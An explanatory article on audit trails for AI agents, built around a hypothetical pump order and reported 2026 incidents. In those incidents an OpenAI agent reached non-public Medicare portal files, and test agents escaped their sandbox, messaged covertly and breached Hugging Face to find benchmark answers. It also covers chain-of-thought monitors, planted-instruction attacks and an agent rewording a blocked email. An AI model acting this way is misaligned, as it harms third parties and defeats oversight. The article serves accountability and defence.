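# Action Logs and Audit Trails for AI Agents Working Across Organisations

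## What an audit trail for an AI agent is

An audit trail is a set of log entries complete and clearly ordered enough for someone else to reconstruct what happened. The computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as a chronological record that runs from the inception of an operation to its result. Companies have long kept such records of what their employees and software do, but AI agents are a newer subject. An AI agent uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through software tools over several steps. For example, it might search a catalogue, compare prices, fill in an order and pay.

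An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts. The language model often comes from a different organisation, the model provider, and the systems the agent acts on may belong to another, the counterparty. Each holds part of the record, in its own format and under its own rules. As of December 2026, they had no common standard for combining the parts.

For example, a buyer at company A asks the company's purchasing agent for 40 pumps. The agent, which runs on a language model from provider M, delegates the job to a sourcing agent at company B. The sourcing agent orders and pays through supplier C, which ships 400 pumps instead of 40.

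The extra zero could have several causes. The buyer may have mistyped. A's agent may have lost the figure while summarising a long conversation. B's agent may have taken 40 to mean 40 boxes of ten, or followed an instruction that someone planted on a web page. C's order system may have a fault. A, B, C and M each hold some of the evidence, and each has an interest in showing that the mistake was someone else's.

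### The agent loop

What a record can contain depends on how an agent works. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same loop drives agents that buy pumps:

1. Software around the model assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's latest message.
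2. The software sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request giving the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
3. If the model has returned a tool call, the software executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

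One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls. The model only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into a search, an order or a payment.

At each step, then, the model has only its training and the prompt for that step to go on. Someone who kept every prompt would know what information the model had been given when it asked for 400 pumps. But prompts grow, and every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a conversation nears the limit, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted so that the operator cannot read it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which compaction methods kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. A quantity or a spending limit could be lost this way halfway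 through a purchase, and unless the harness had recorded the context before and after compaction, the log would show only that the agent ordered the wrong number.

### Where a record can be made

The model provider, M, is one candidate for keeping the audit trail. M receives every prompt in full and generates every reply, so it could hold a very complete record of what the model read, but it may keep none of it. Codex makes each request self-contained partly to suit customers who have opted for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not store their data. M also doesn't see tool calls being executed. It learns the outcome only from text that the harness writes into the next prompt.

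The harness can record the most, because prompts, tool calls, results, approvals and handovers to other agents all pass through it. Shah and Kathrotia describe it as where audit evidence is "produced or lost". They want harness code to write each entry, because a model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong, and to keep the entries in a store that the agent cannot modify. This protects the log from the agent but not from the operator, who owns the harness. Their design leaves an operator who can rewrite the store out of scope. In a dispute between A and C, A's harness log is therefore still A's own account.

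A gateway is separate software that tool calls pass through on their way out. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes one that intercepts each call, attaches an identifier for the delegation behind it, and writes an entry in a common vocabulary of actions such as "read", "write" and "share". The gateway doesn't inspect prompts or the content of documents, which is good for privacy but means that its entries don't show why the agent asked for 400. It also doesn't record calls that bypass it.

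Last, the counterparty can record what arrived. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, agent and service each record their own behaviour, and that the service record the request as it observed it rather than as the agent reported it. (The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expired in November 2026.) The service's entry is valuable because the agent's operator did not write it. But C can record only the order it received from B's agent, and sees nothing of the buyer at A. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that they have no solution for a service that refuses to record what happened.

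In *Visibility into AI Agents*, an early policy proposal for activity logs, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggested that both the organisations deploying agents and the providers of tools keep records of certain inputs and outputs, so that investigators could trace an incident afterwards. They argued that a deployer's logs would show how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's logs would show more about the effects of the tool itself. They wanted more detailed logs for riskier activities. They did not call for immediate adoption, because they first wanted a better understanding of such measures and of how to limit their harms. They worried about concentration of power, and also about privacy, since detailed logs of an agent can amount to detailed logs of the person using it.

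### Logs, traces, audit trails and provenance

People use several words for these records, and the differences matter once a second organisation has to rely on them.

A debugging log is the simplest kind of record. OpenTelemetry's *Observability Primer*, the introduction to a widely used set of tools for monitoring software, defines a log as a timestamped message from a service that may not be tied to a particular user request. A programmer reads it to find out why something broke. A trace follows one request through several services. It consists of spans, each recording the name, times and other details of one piece of work. If A, B and C all passed along the same trace identifier, a trace could connect the buyer's request to the order that reached C.

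An audit trail may draw on both, but it has a different reader. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that debugging tools are built on the assumption that the log can be changed and that one party both writes and reads it. That is reasonable for a company fixing its own software, but the reader of an audit trail may be a customer, a regulator or the other side in a lawsuit, who has no reason to take the writer's word. The trail therefore has to contain enough to settle a question its writer might prefer to leave open, and to reveal any later alteration.

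Provenance is a record of what a result was derived from, by which activity and under whose responsibility. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's data model for provenance, describes it in terms of entities, activities and agents, where an "agent" can be a person, an organisation or running software. C's order form is an entity, the sourcing work is the activity that produced it, and B's software acted on behalf of B, which retains some responsibility for the outcome. Under *PROV-DM*, showing that an activity used one thing and produced another does not establish that the second came from the first. A painter, for example, may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, a price list may have been in the language model's prompt when it chose 400 without influencing the choice. A good record can establish what the model had read, but it is much harder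 to establish which part of it led to the decision.

### Hashes and signatures

Hashes and digital signatures help a reader rely on a log that somebody else wrote. A hash is a short value computed from data. Barker's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* explains that any change to the data will almost certainly produce a different hash, so a reader who holds the original hash can detect if an order for 40 pumps has been changed to 400. The reader must get that hash from somewhere a forger cannot alter it, because anyone who changes an entry can also compute a new hash for it. A digital signature ties data to a signer, who keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software typically hashes the data and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, which anyone with the public key can check. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), this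 reveals unauthorised changes, identifies the signatory and makes it hard for the signatory to disown the signature later. It works only as long as the private key stays secret, and it doesn't show whether the signed statement is true. If B's harness records the wrong quantity and signs it, the signature will still pass the check.

### Why ordinary logs fall short

C's server log will probably contain a time, a network address, an account name and a line showing that an order for 400 pumps arrived and was paid for. Each entry may be accurate. Kuehlewind and Birkholz write that such a log typically records "payment executed" without clearly linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the task was delegated.

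Delegation is the hardest of these to recover afterwards. Suppose a second buyer at A had asked the same purchasing agent for 360 pumps on the same afternoon. The total of 400 might then be correct, or one buyer's request might have been mixed into the other's order, and the entries could look identical in both cases. Mishra and Sharad prove more generally that if entries do not record which delegation an action belongs to, at least two different assignments of actions to delegations fit the same log and the same traces. (Their worked example fails because its two assignments pick out the same three actions, but the proof does not depend on it.) The result is almost obvious, but it means that later analysis cannot supply the missing information, so software has to record it when the agent acts. A session number is not enough, because retries and helper agents can spread one delegation over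 several sessions.

Few organisations seem to have this information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The paper cautions that the sample may not be representative. It also notes that an agent in the middle of a chain may discard or summarise the task the human authorised. Even perfect logs at B would not help if A's agent had passed on "find pumps" without the number.

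Approvals go missing because nobody required them, not because they are especially difficult to record. Shah and Kathrotia report that when researchers replayed existing recordings of agent runs through an automatic policy checker, the recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark whose rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and found 1,039 confirmations. The contrast suggests that approvals appear in the record when someone requires them, although these are research recordings and company logs may be better or worse.

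This kind of gap can prevent an investigation from reaching a conclusion. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers rules such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Checking a log against such a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If the log doesn't record approvals, every check of that rule ends in the third outcome, no matter how many entries the log has. The paper also describes an agent that tries to send an email and is blocked by a policy. The agent rewrites the message, and a human approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an investigator can't tell whether the agent got approval or found a way around the block.

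### Five questions for an investigator

An investigator of the pump order needs answers to five questions. They are close to those Nian and colleagues set for an auditor, but with "who was responsible?" split into one question about the agent and another about the authority behind it. The investigator can then use the answers to judge whether anyone broke A's purchasing rules.

1. **What did the agents do?** B's log should contain the order as it left, and C's log the order as it arrived. If the quantities differ, the error lies between them.
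2. **Which agent did it?** An account name at C may identify company B without identifying the particular agent, or the version of it, that placed the order.
3. **On whose authority?** The buyer asked for 40. Whether B's agent had permission to buy and pay for 400 depends on what A's agent passed on, and on whether anyone approved the larger number.
4. **On what information did it act?** The prompt to look for is the one just before 400 first appears. If that happened inside B's agent, neither A nor C has ever seen it.
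5. **Can the investigator trust the records?** A, B and C each wrote their own entries, and each had time to edit them after the 400 pumps arrived.

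## The 2026 Medicare portal incident and its logs

In September 2026 Australian officials had to work out from an incomplete record what an AI agent had done three months earlier. The case was simpler than the pump order because it centred on two organisations. OpenAI was both the agent's operator and its model provider, and the counterparty was Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June an experimental OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on the agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where anyone can generate statistical reports. Neither organisation appears to have noticed at the time.

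OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published in late September, contains an apology and the company's account of the incident. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes much of it. The agent was asked to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI sets its models many such questions to train them to find and interpret public information. This model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had trouble finding the figures and, by OpenAI's account, tried to get them by taking actions that the company had not authorised.

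Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The dates when Services Australia contacted the signals directorate and OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a compilation of press reports and company statements.

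| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 am | The agent reaches non-public parts of the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
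| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity |
| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator know |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the incident a "hack" in public |
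| 23 November | The minister for government services tables the correspondence |

Press reports put the delay between the access and the email at 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. But they used the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email. The delay is 83 days when both dates are in the same country's time. The error is harmless here, but it is the sort of mistake people make when they combine two organisations' records by hand.

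### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI found the Medicare access only because of a different incident, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to its technical report, it had turned off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out anyway, exchanged messages through unapproved channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Their main aim was to find answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

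For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face detected the activity, contained it and announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI discovered what its agents had been doing inside its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realised that the attackers were its own agents. The credentials linked the two companies' findings as a trace identifier would have, but only four days after the companies first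 spoke, and largely by luck.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that Hugging Face had begun its own forensic reconstruction before the two teams made contact. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the companies' early accounts differed materially on the route into Hugging Face's systems. The companies then worked on the reconstruction together. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events on both networks. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

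OpenAI's records contained warnings well before July. In late May, one of its internal teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know the significance of those messages. They rebuilt the affected system and unintentionally cleared the agents' message board. Other records survived, since OpenAI could still quote an agent's reasoning from 12 May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company conceded in the technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

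OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which read the text a model produces while reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these evaluations. When it later ran its current monitors on the stored records, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

After the incident, OpenAI began reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity to find other organisations that its agents had affected. Information Age reports that the review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By 12 August, OpenAI had identified the Medicare portal as one of the affected systems. OpenAI has put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at over $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

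The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, five weeks after an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system. Services Australia heard about its own case seven weeks after that notice.

### What each side could see

OpenAI's record of the incident should be much more complete than Services Australia's. Its harness could have recorded the task, the model's reasoning, every tool call and the portal's responses, and the company's statements about what the agent was looking for almost certainly came from these records. But OpenAI could not see inside the portal, so it could not tell from its own logs which files Services Australia meant to be public. The same problem arose at the Victorian Department of Health, which OpenAI's agents had also visited. OpenAI said it was unclear to what extent the information they retrieved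 there should have been accessible, because that depended on the department's access policies.

Services Australia had those policies for its own portal, along with any server logs it had kept and any files left on the machine. It has said little publicly about what the logs contained. The portal let visitors in as guests, so an entry from June would probably show a network address and a request, but nothing connecting them to OpenAI or to a question about skin medicines. Albanese said the system had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, which he may have learned from the agency's logs or from OpenAI. Jane Hume, deputy leader of the opposition Liberal Party, found it alarming that the government learned of the access only when OpenAI reported it, according to SBS News' *Jane Hume says 'we're missing the point' on OpenAI Medicare breach* (2026).

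When the email arrived, the agency first checked whether the vulnerability existed. The confirmation on 15 September established that somebody could have got in, but not what this agent did in June. Establishing that requires logs from June, which the agency would have to have kept for nearly three months without knowing that it would need them.

### What remained in dispute

OpenAI's statements differ on whether the model accessed credentials. In the email of 10 September, its security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. In the public account less than three weeks later, the company said the model had run commands and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The continuing review may have found evidence of credential access in the meantime, or the two teams may have meant different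 things by "credentials". An outsider who could read the log entries would know which explanation is correct.

OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back, and its public account confirmed that the model "wrote files". Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server, but two weeks after the email this was still disputed. On 24 September, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) described it as an allegation under forensic investigation that OpenAI's published account did not support. The next day, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) suggested that the files might be temporary images, which the portal had for years saved whenever a visitor requested a chart. Those images may explain some of what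 officials found, but they don't explain the test file. The number of files and the contents of the others are still not public.

It is harder to settle whether the access was a hack. Martin reviewed archived copies of the website and found that the portal's own code sent visitors to a part of the service that required no login, so the agent may simply have gone where the site directed it. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told him it was unclear whether this would be a hack in the normal sense. This is a good argument about how the agent got in, but open guest access does not explain why the agent ran commands or retrieved credentials. OpenAI had not yet published those details when Martin wrote. Services Australia also confirmed a vulnerability. As of early October, Bot Mutiny had found no report of a ruling that the access was unlawful, and the government was still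 investigating.

Both sides say that they have no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed, but nobody independent has confirmed it.

Martin reported on 25 September that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, and neither appears to have done so since. The papers tabled in November are correspondence, which shows when officials learned things but not what the agent sent to the server. The government also set up a taskforce and a "rapid review" by its agencies, but the review's findings did not appear to be public as of early December. Officials may know more than the public, because OpenAI offered in its first email to brief the agency and provide "supporting evidence".

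In October Anthropic, another company in a similar position, told a parliamentary committee that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. This may well be true, but it relies on the company's own reading of records that it holds itself.

### Traces on other websites

Some evidence came from a third party, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, which studied public records kept by urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses. According to Martin, Transluce found that groups of agents had probed three websites in May and June: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a digital library at the University of New Mexico, and Data USA. The agents used recognised attack techniques while attempting ordinary data retrieval, and Transluce linked them to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. Bot Mutiny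 also reports a later Transluce finding of rudimentary hacking attempts against websites of the US Education Department and Canada's national library and archive. Officials in both countries saw no sign of compromise.

Traces like these have an important advantage over either side's logs because neither side chose what to publish. But they contain little detail, because a scanning service can record which address somebody requested and when, not the agent's task, its reasoning or its operator's instructions. Transluce therefore had to infer whose agents they were. OpenAI's response gives the inference some support. A spokesperson said that much of the activity appeared to overlap with cases in its own review, and the company has separately acknowledged that its agents tried and failed to get around access controls at the Australian institute.

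It is less clear whether Transluce had seen the Medicare agent itself. Information Age reported that the agent had tried to get non-public data from the institute shortly before it turned to the Medicare portal. A connection is therefore plausible, but many OpenAI agents may have visited the institute over those two months, and no public information links a particular scan to a particular run.

OpenAI notified the institute on 24 September, around the time Transluce published. It had told Services Australia and the Victorian health department two weeks earlier. OpenAI says the activity at the institute fell below its disclosure thresholds because the material the agents obtained seemed to be public. It has not otherwise said what the thresholds are. An organisation that has to rely on the operator for notice will hear only about what the operator considers serious, but many security teams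 would also want to know about an unsuccessful break-in attempt.

### Where the 83 days went

The delay had two main parts. For about 54 days, from 19 June to 12 August, nobody at OpenAI had documented the access. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the access but Services Australia did not.

More logging would not necessarily have shortened the first part, because OpenAI had kept enough records to reconstruct the access eight weeks later. No person or software had read them while they were fresh. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced measures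 to prevent a repeat, as Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Services Australia could in principle have noticed the agent first, as Hugging Face did, but it had a harder task because a single visitor to a public statistics portal stands out much less than an intrusion across dozens of servers.

The second part is harder to excuse. OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But after 29 days it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, which is roughly what a preliminary notice would have looked like. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged botching its response.

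In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had gone public within two days of the first alert. The difference may have been that Hugging Face had already published its own evidence, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter to itself for long. Services Australia had no evidence of its own to compare and no reason to ask OpenAI about the incident.

OpenAI also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The statement followed a Reuters story about another episode, which the company calls the "wiki incident". Existing incident-reporting law may cover some of these reports, but a company can report an incident by email even without a standard.

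### What a shared trail would have settled

Suppose that OpenAI and Services Australia had each kept entries for the morning of 19 June, with a common identifier, and had let an investigator read both sets. Several of the disputed points would have become matters of looking things up:

- **Which files did the agent write?** The investigator could match each write in OpenAI's log to a file and a time on the server, and separate the agent's files from the chart images.
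- **Did it obtain credentials?** The portal's replies would be in OpenAI's log, and Services Australia could say whether anything in them was a working credential.
- **Did the system refuse it, and what did it do next?** The agency's entries would show the refusals. OpenAI's would show whether the model had recognised them as refusals or treated them as technical faults.
- **What had OpenAI told it to do?** The company says that its models are supposed to use published statistics. The prompt would show whether this model had any such instruction.
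- **Was it the same agent that visited the health institute?** An identifier for the run, if the institute had recorded it too, would answer this directly.

A shared identifier would also have helped with the search. Once OpenAI had found one bad run, the agencies could have looked for others in their own logs without waiting for the company to work through billions of them.

The trail would have given the investigator better facts, but they would still have had to decide whether this was a hack under the law. That depends on what legally counts as authorisation, and on whether letting everyone into a portal as a guest also gives them permission for whatever they manage to do there. The logs also could not have proved that no personal data leaked by a route that neither side recorded.

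The logs would not show the reasons for the month-long delay between 12 August and 10 September either, because those lie in what people at OpenAI wrote and said to each other, which an agent's log does not record. OpenAI has not released those messages, but the Australian side of the delay is easier to follow because a senator asked for the correspondence and the government tabled it. Those papers show that the email arrived before dawn on a Thursday, that the security team checked the inbox once a day, and that a weekend passed before the team began to validate the report.

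## What each log entry must contain

Most disputed points in the Medicare case were about what the agent had done. To prevent a repeat, an investigator also has to find out why the agent did it, which can require quite different records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the records that would reveal them. It borrows this approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an airline's management down to a pilot's mistake.

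### Causes and the records that reveal them

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors come with the agent and include its training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its harness. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vaguely worded request, a faulty tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. "Cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour here and doesn't imply that it thinks like a person.

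The pump order could have gone wrong in any of these ways:

| Possible cause of the 400 pumps | Group | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A's harness lost the quantity when it shortened the conversation | System | Harness logs and the harness's change log |
| Someone planted an instruction on a web page | Contextual | The text of the page as the agent received it |
| C's shopping cart still held 360 pumps from an earlier session | Contextual | The contents of the cart before and after the order |
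| B's agent took 40 to mean 40 boxes of ten | Cognitive | The prompt, the model's reasoning and its tool call |

Several causes can combine. If B's agent obeyed an instruction planted in a page, the page was a contextual cause, but B's harness may also have lacked a filter to catch the instruction. Recording both causes is useful because B can repair its harness even if it can't control the page.

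Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three kinds of information. The first is activity logs, which should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first one's work. The second is system documentation, including a log of changes to the model and harness. The third is information about tools: their versions, the permissions the agent had, the errors they returned, and their state before, during and after the agent used them. Some of this may never reach the agent's own log. In the leftover cart example, B's log could show a correct order for 40, and only C could explain the other 360.

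Change logs can help investigators work out why a system's behaviour changed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company was unsure why. It suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. Without a record of those changes, an outsider could not have formed that hypothesis.

The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues used public information to identify the malicious email as a contextual cause and the failure to filter it as a system cause. They could not tell whether Copilot had misclassified the hidden text as a request from its user, or had classified it as something else and followed it anyway. To find out, they wanted the email, the intermediate prompts,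 the outputs and the model's reasoning.

The framework is more useful as a checklist of possible explanations than as a method for choosing between them. It includes both a planted instruction and a misunderstanding, but doesn't specify how much evidence an investigator would need to decide between the two. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent", which seems fair.

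### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2026 propose formats for log entries. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the stricter. Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI published the current version, 01, on 19 August, and it expires on 19 February 2027. It is one person's proposal, and in June the IETF's page for the first version listed no area director, the official who would steer a draft towards becoming a standard. Sharif thanks "independent implementers who built production code" on the first version but doesn't name them, and no organisation is publicly known to use the format.

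Each entry is a JSON object, which is a piece of text made up of named fields. Twelve fields are mandatory:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `record_id`, `timestamp` | A unique identifier for the entry, and the time of the event |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | The agent and the version of its software |
| `session_id` | The run to which the entry belongs |
| `action_type`, `action_detail` | The kind of action, and details that depend on the kind |
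| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| `trust_level` | How thoroughly the agent's identity has been verified, from L0 to L4 |
| `record_phase` | Whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | Links to the previous entry, which help reveal later changes |

The seven action types are tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation to a human or a higher authority, error, and lifecycle events such as the start of a session. None of them covers messages from a user, so the buyer's request for 40 pumps would appear, if at all, as a hash in an optional field of another entry.

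The trust levels concern only the agent's identity, so an agent at any level can still make a mistake such as ordering ten times too many pumps. At L0 the agent has no cryptographic identity. At L1 it has its own key but nobody vouches for it, and at L2 an authority does. At L3 the agent and the other party have verified each other. L4 adds continuous monitoring and a check that the identity has not been revoked.

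Version 01 adds `record_phase` to fix a weakness in the first version, under which a company could write its entries after the fact and present them as proof that it had checked each action beforehand. An entry for a denied decision must now come before the action would have run. Systems the draft treats as high-risk also need an entry before any payment, delegation or change to an outside system, and another afterwards with the result. An investigator could then see that a policy had blocked an agent's first attempt at an action, even if a later attempt went through.

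The change also gives "success" two meanings. In an entry written after the action, it means that the action worked, but in one written beforehand it means only that the agent had permission to proceed. Someone who searched B's log for successful orders without checking the phase could count an order that C never received. Sharif's worked example has a related slip, because it labels a tool call as recorded before execution but includes the 145 milliseconds that the call took.

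Here is how B's gateway might record the pump order in this format. The comments mark the fields that an ordinary web server log would lack, and are not part of the format.

```
{
  "record_id": "5b0e6c1a-7d42-4f19-9c83-2e6a1f0b7d54",      // lacking
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:03:22.410Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:sourcing.company-b.example",       // lacking
  "agent_version": "3.4.1",                                 // lacking
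  "session_id": "c2d7f3b8-10ae-4b6c-8f25-93d1e07a4c66",     // lacking
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "place_order",
    "parameters_hash": "8f3a61d0..."                        // lacking
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L2",                                      // lacking
  "record_phase": "post_execution",                         // lacking
  "parent_record_id": "e91b5d27-6c3f-4a08-b7d4-50f8a2c61e39", // lacking
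  "prev_hash": "41c9e7b2...",                               // lacking
  "recording_component": "urn:gateway:company-b.example",   // lacking
  "model_id": "provider-m-large-2026-10"                    // lacking
}
```

A web server log would record the time, the address the request went to, and a status code that roughly matches the outcome. It might also record an account name, but that would identify company B, not this agent.

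The entry contains a lot that C's log does not, but it omits the quantity ordered, 400. Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from the log to protect privacy, so the entry has only a hash of the order's parameters. B may keep the original in a separate system and link it to the entry, but the draft doesn't require this. If B has deleted the original, an investigator must get the quantity from C or rely on less direct evidence. For example, an optional field for the estimated cost might show that the order was suspiciously expensive.

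The hash is still useful if C cooperates. C can hash the order it received and compare the result with B's entry. If they match, the order did not change on the way. But both companies must format the parameters identically, down to the spaces, and the draft doesn't specify how to do this for tool calls. The hash also gives only limited privacy. An investigator, or a competitor with a stolen log, who knew everything about the order except the quantity could find it by hashing the order with 1, 2, 3 and so on until the result matched.

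An entry for a decision can include the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered, but these optional fields deserve more scepticism because the draft doesn't specify how to measure either. If the software simply prompts the model for them, it will get plausible numbers, and a confidence of 0.97 will look far more exact in an audit than it is.

### The Verifiable Agent Conversation Records draft

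*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach and keeps the conversation itself. Henk Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, also co-wrote the auditing architecture discussed earlier. An early working copy, *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), credits the format's session-replay part to XOR, whose web domain appears in Tobias Heldt's email address. The newest version found is also numbered 01 and is dated 31 August 2026.

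A record contains some information about the session, including the model and its provider, followed by a list of entries. There are five types:

- **Message.** Input from a user, or a reply from the agent. The text is optional, because some agents store it in nested entries.
- **Tool call.** The name of the tool and the arguments passed to it, both mandatory.
- **Tool result.** What the tool returned, with optional fields for its status and for an identifier that matches it to the call.
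- **Reasoning.** The text the model produced while working out what to do, where the provider makes it available. It may be encrypted.
- **System event.** Anything else about the session, such as its start, its end or a change of permissions.

The pump order becomes much easier to read:

```
{
  "type": "tool-call",
  "name": "place_order",
  "input": { "item": "pump", "quantity": 400 },
  "call-id": "call-212",
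  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:03:22.410Z"
}
```

The drawback is that the log now holds everything that passed through the conversation. Birkholz and colleagues warn that this may include passwords, business secrets and inferences about people's health or politics. They recommend that software let operators remove common kinds of sensitive text. A missing passage could then be either a redaction or a gap in the record.

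In the February version of the draft, Birkholz and colleagues review eleven regulatory frameworks and find that most demand precise times. Yet the draft makes the timestamp optional in every type of entry, as well as the start and end of the session, so a valid record can contain no times at all. The entries are ordered, which helps within one session but not when someone tries to align B's record with C's.

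A second problem is that a message of type "user" can come from a person or from another agent. A request typed by the buyer could therefore look the same in B's record as one written by A's purchasing agent, even though it matters a great deal which of them first mentioned 400.

The format was clearly designed for coding agents. It has fields for the working directory and the lines of a file the agent wrote, but none for a price, a supplier or an approval. Operators can add their own fields anywhere, so B could record approvals as system events while A put them in messages. Both would follow the format, but a program written to find approvals in one company's records would miss them in the other's.

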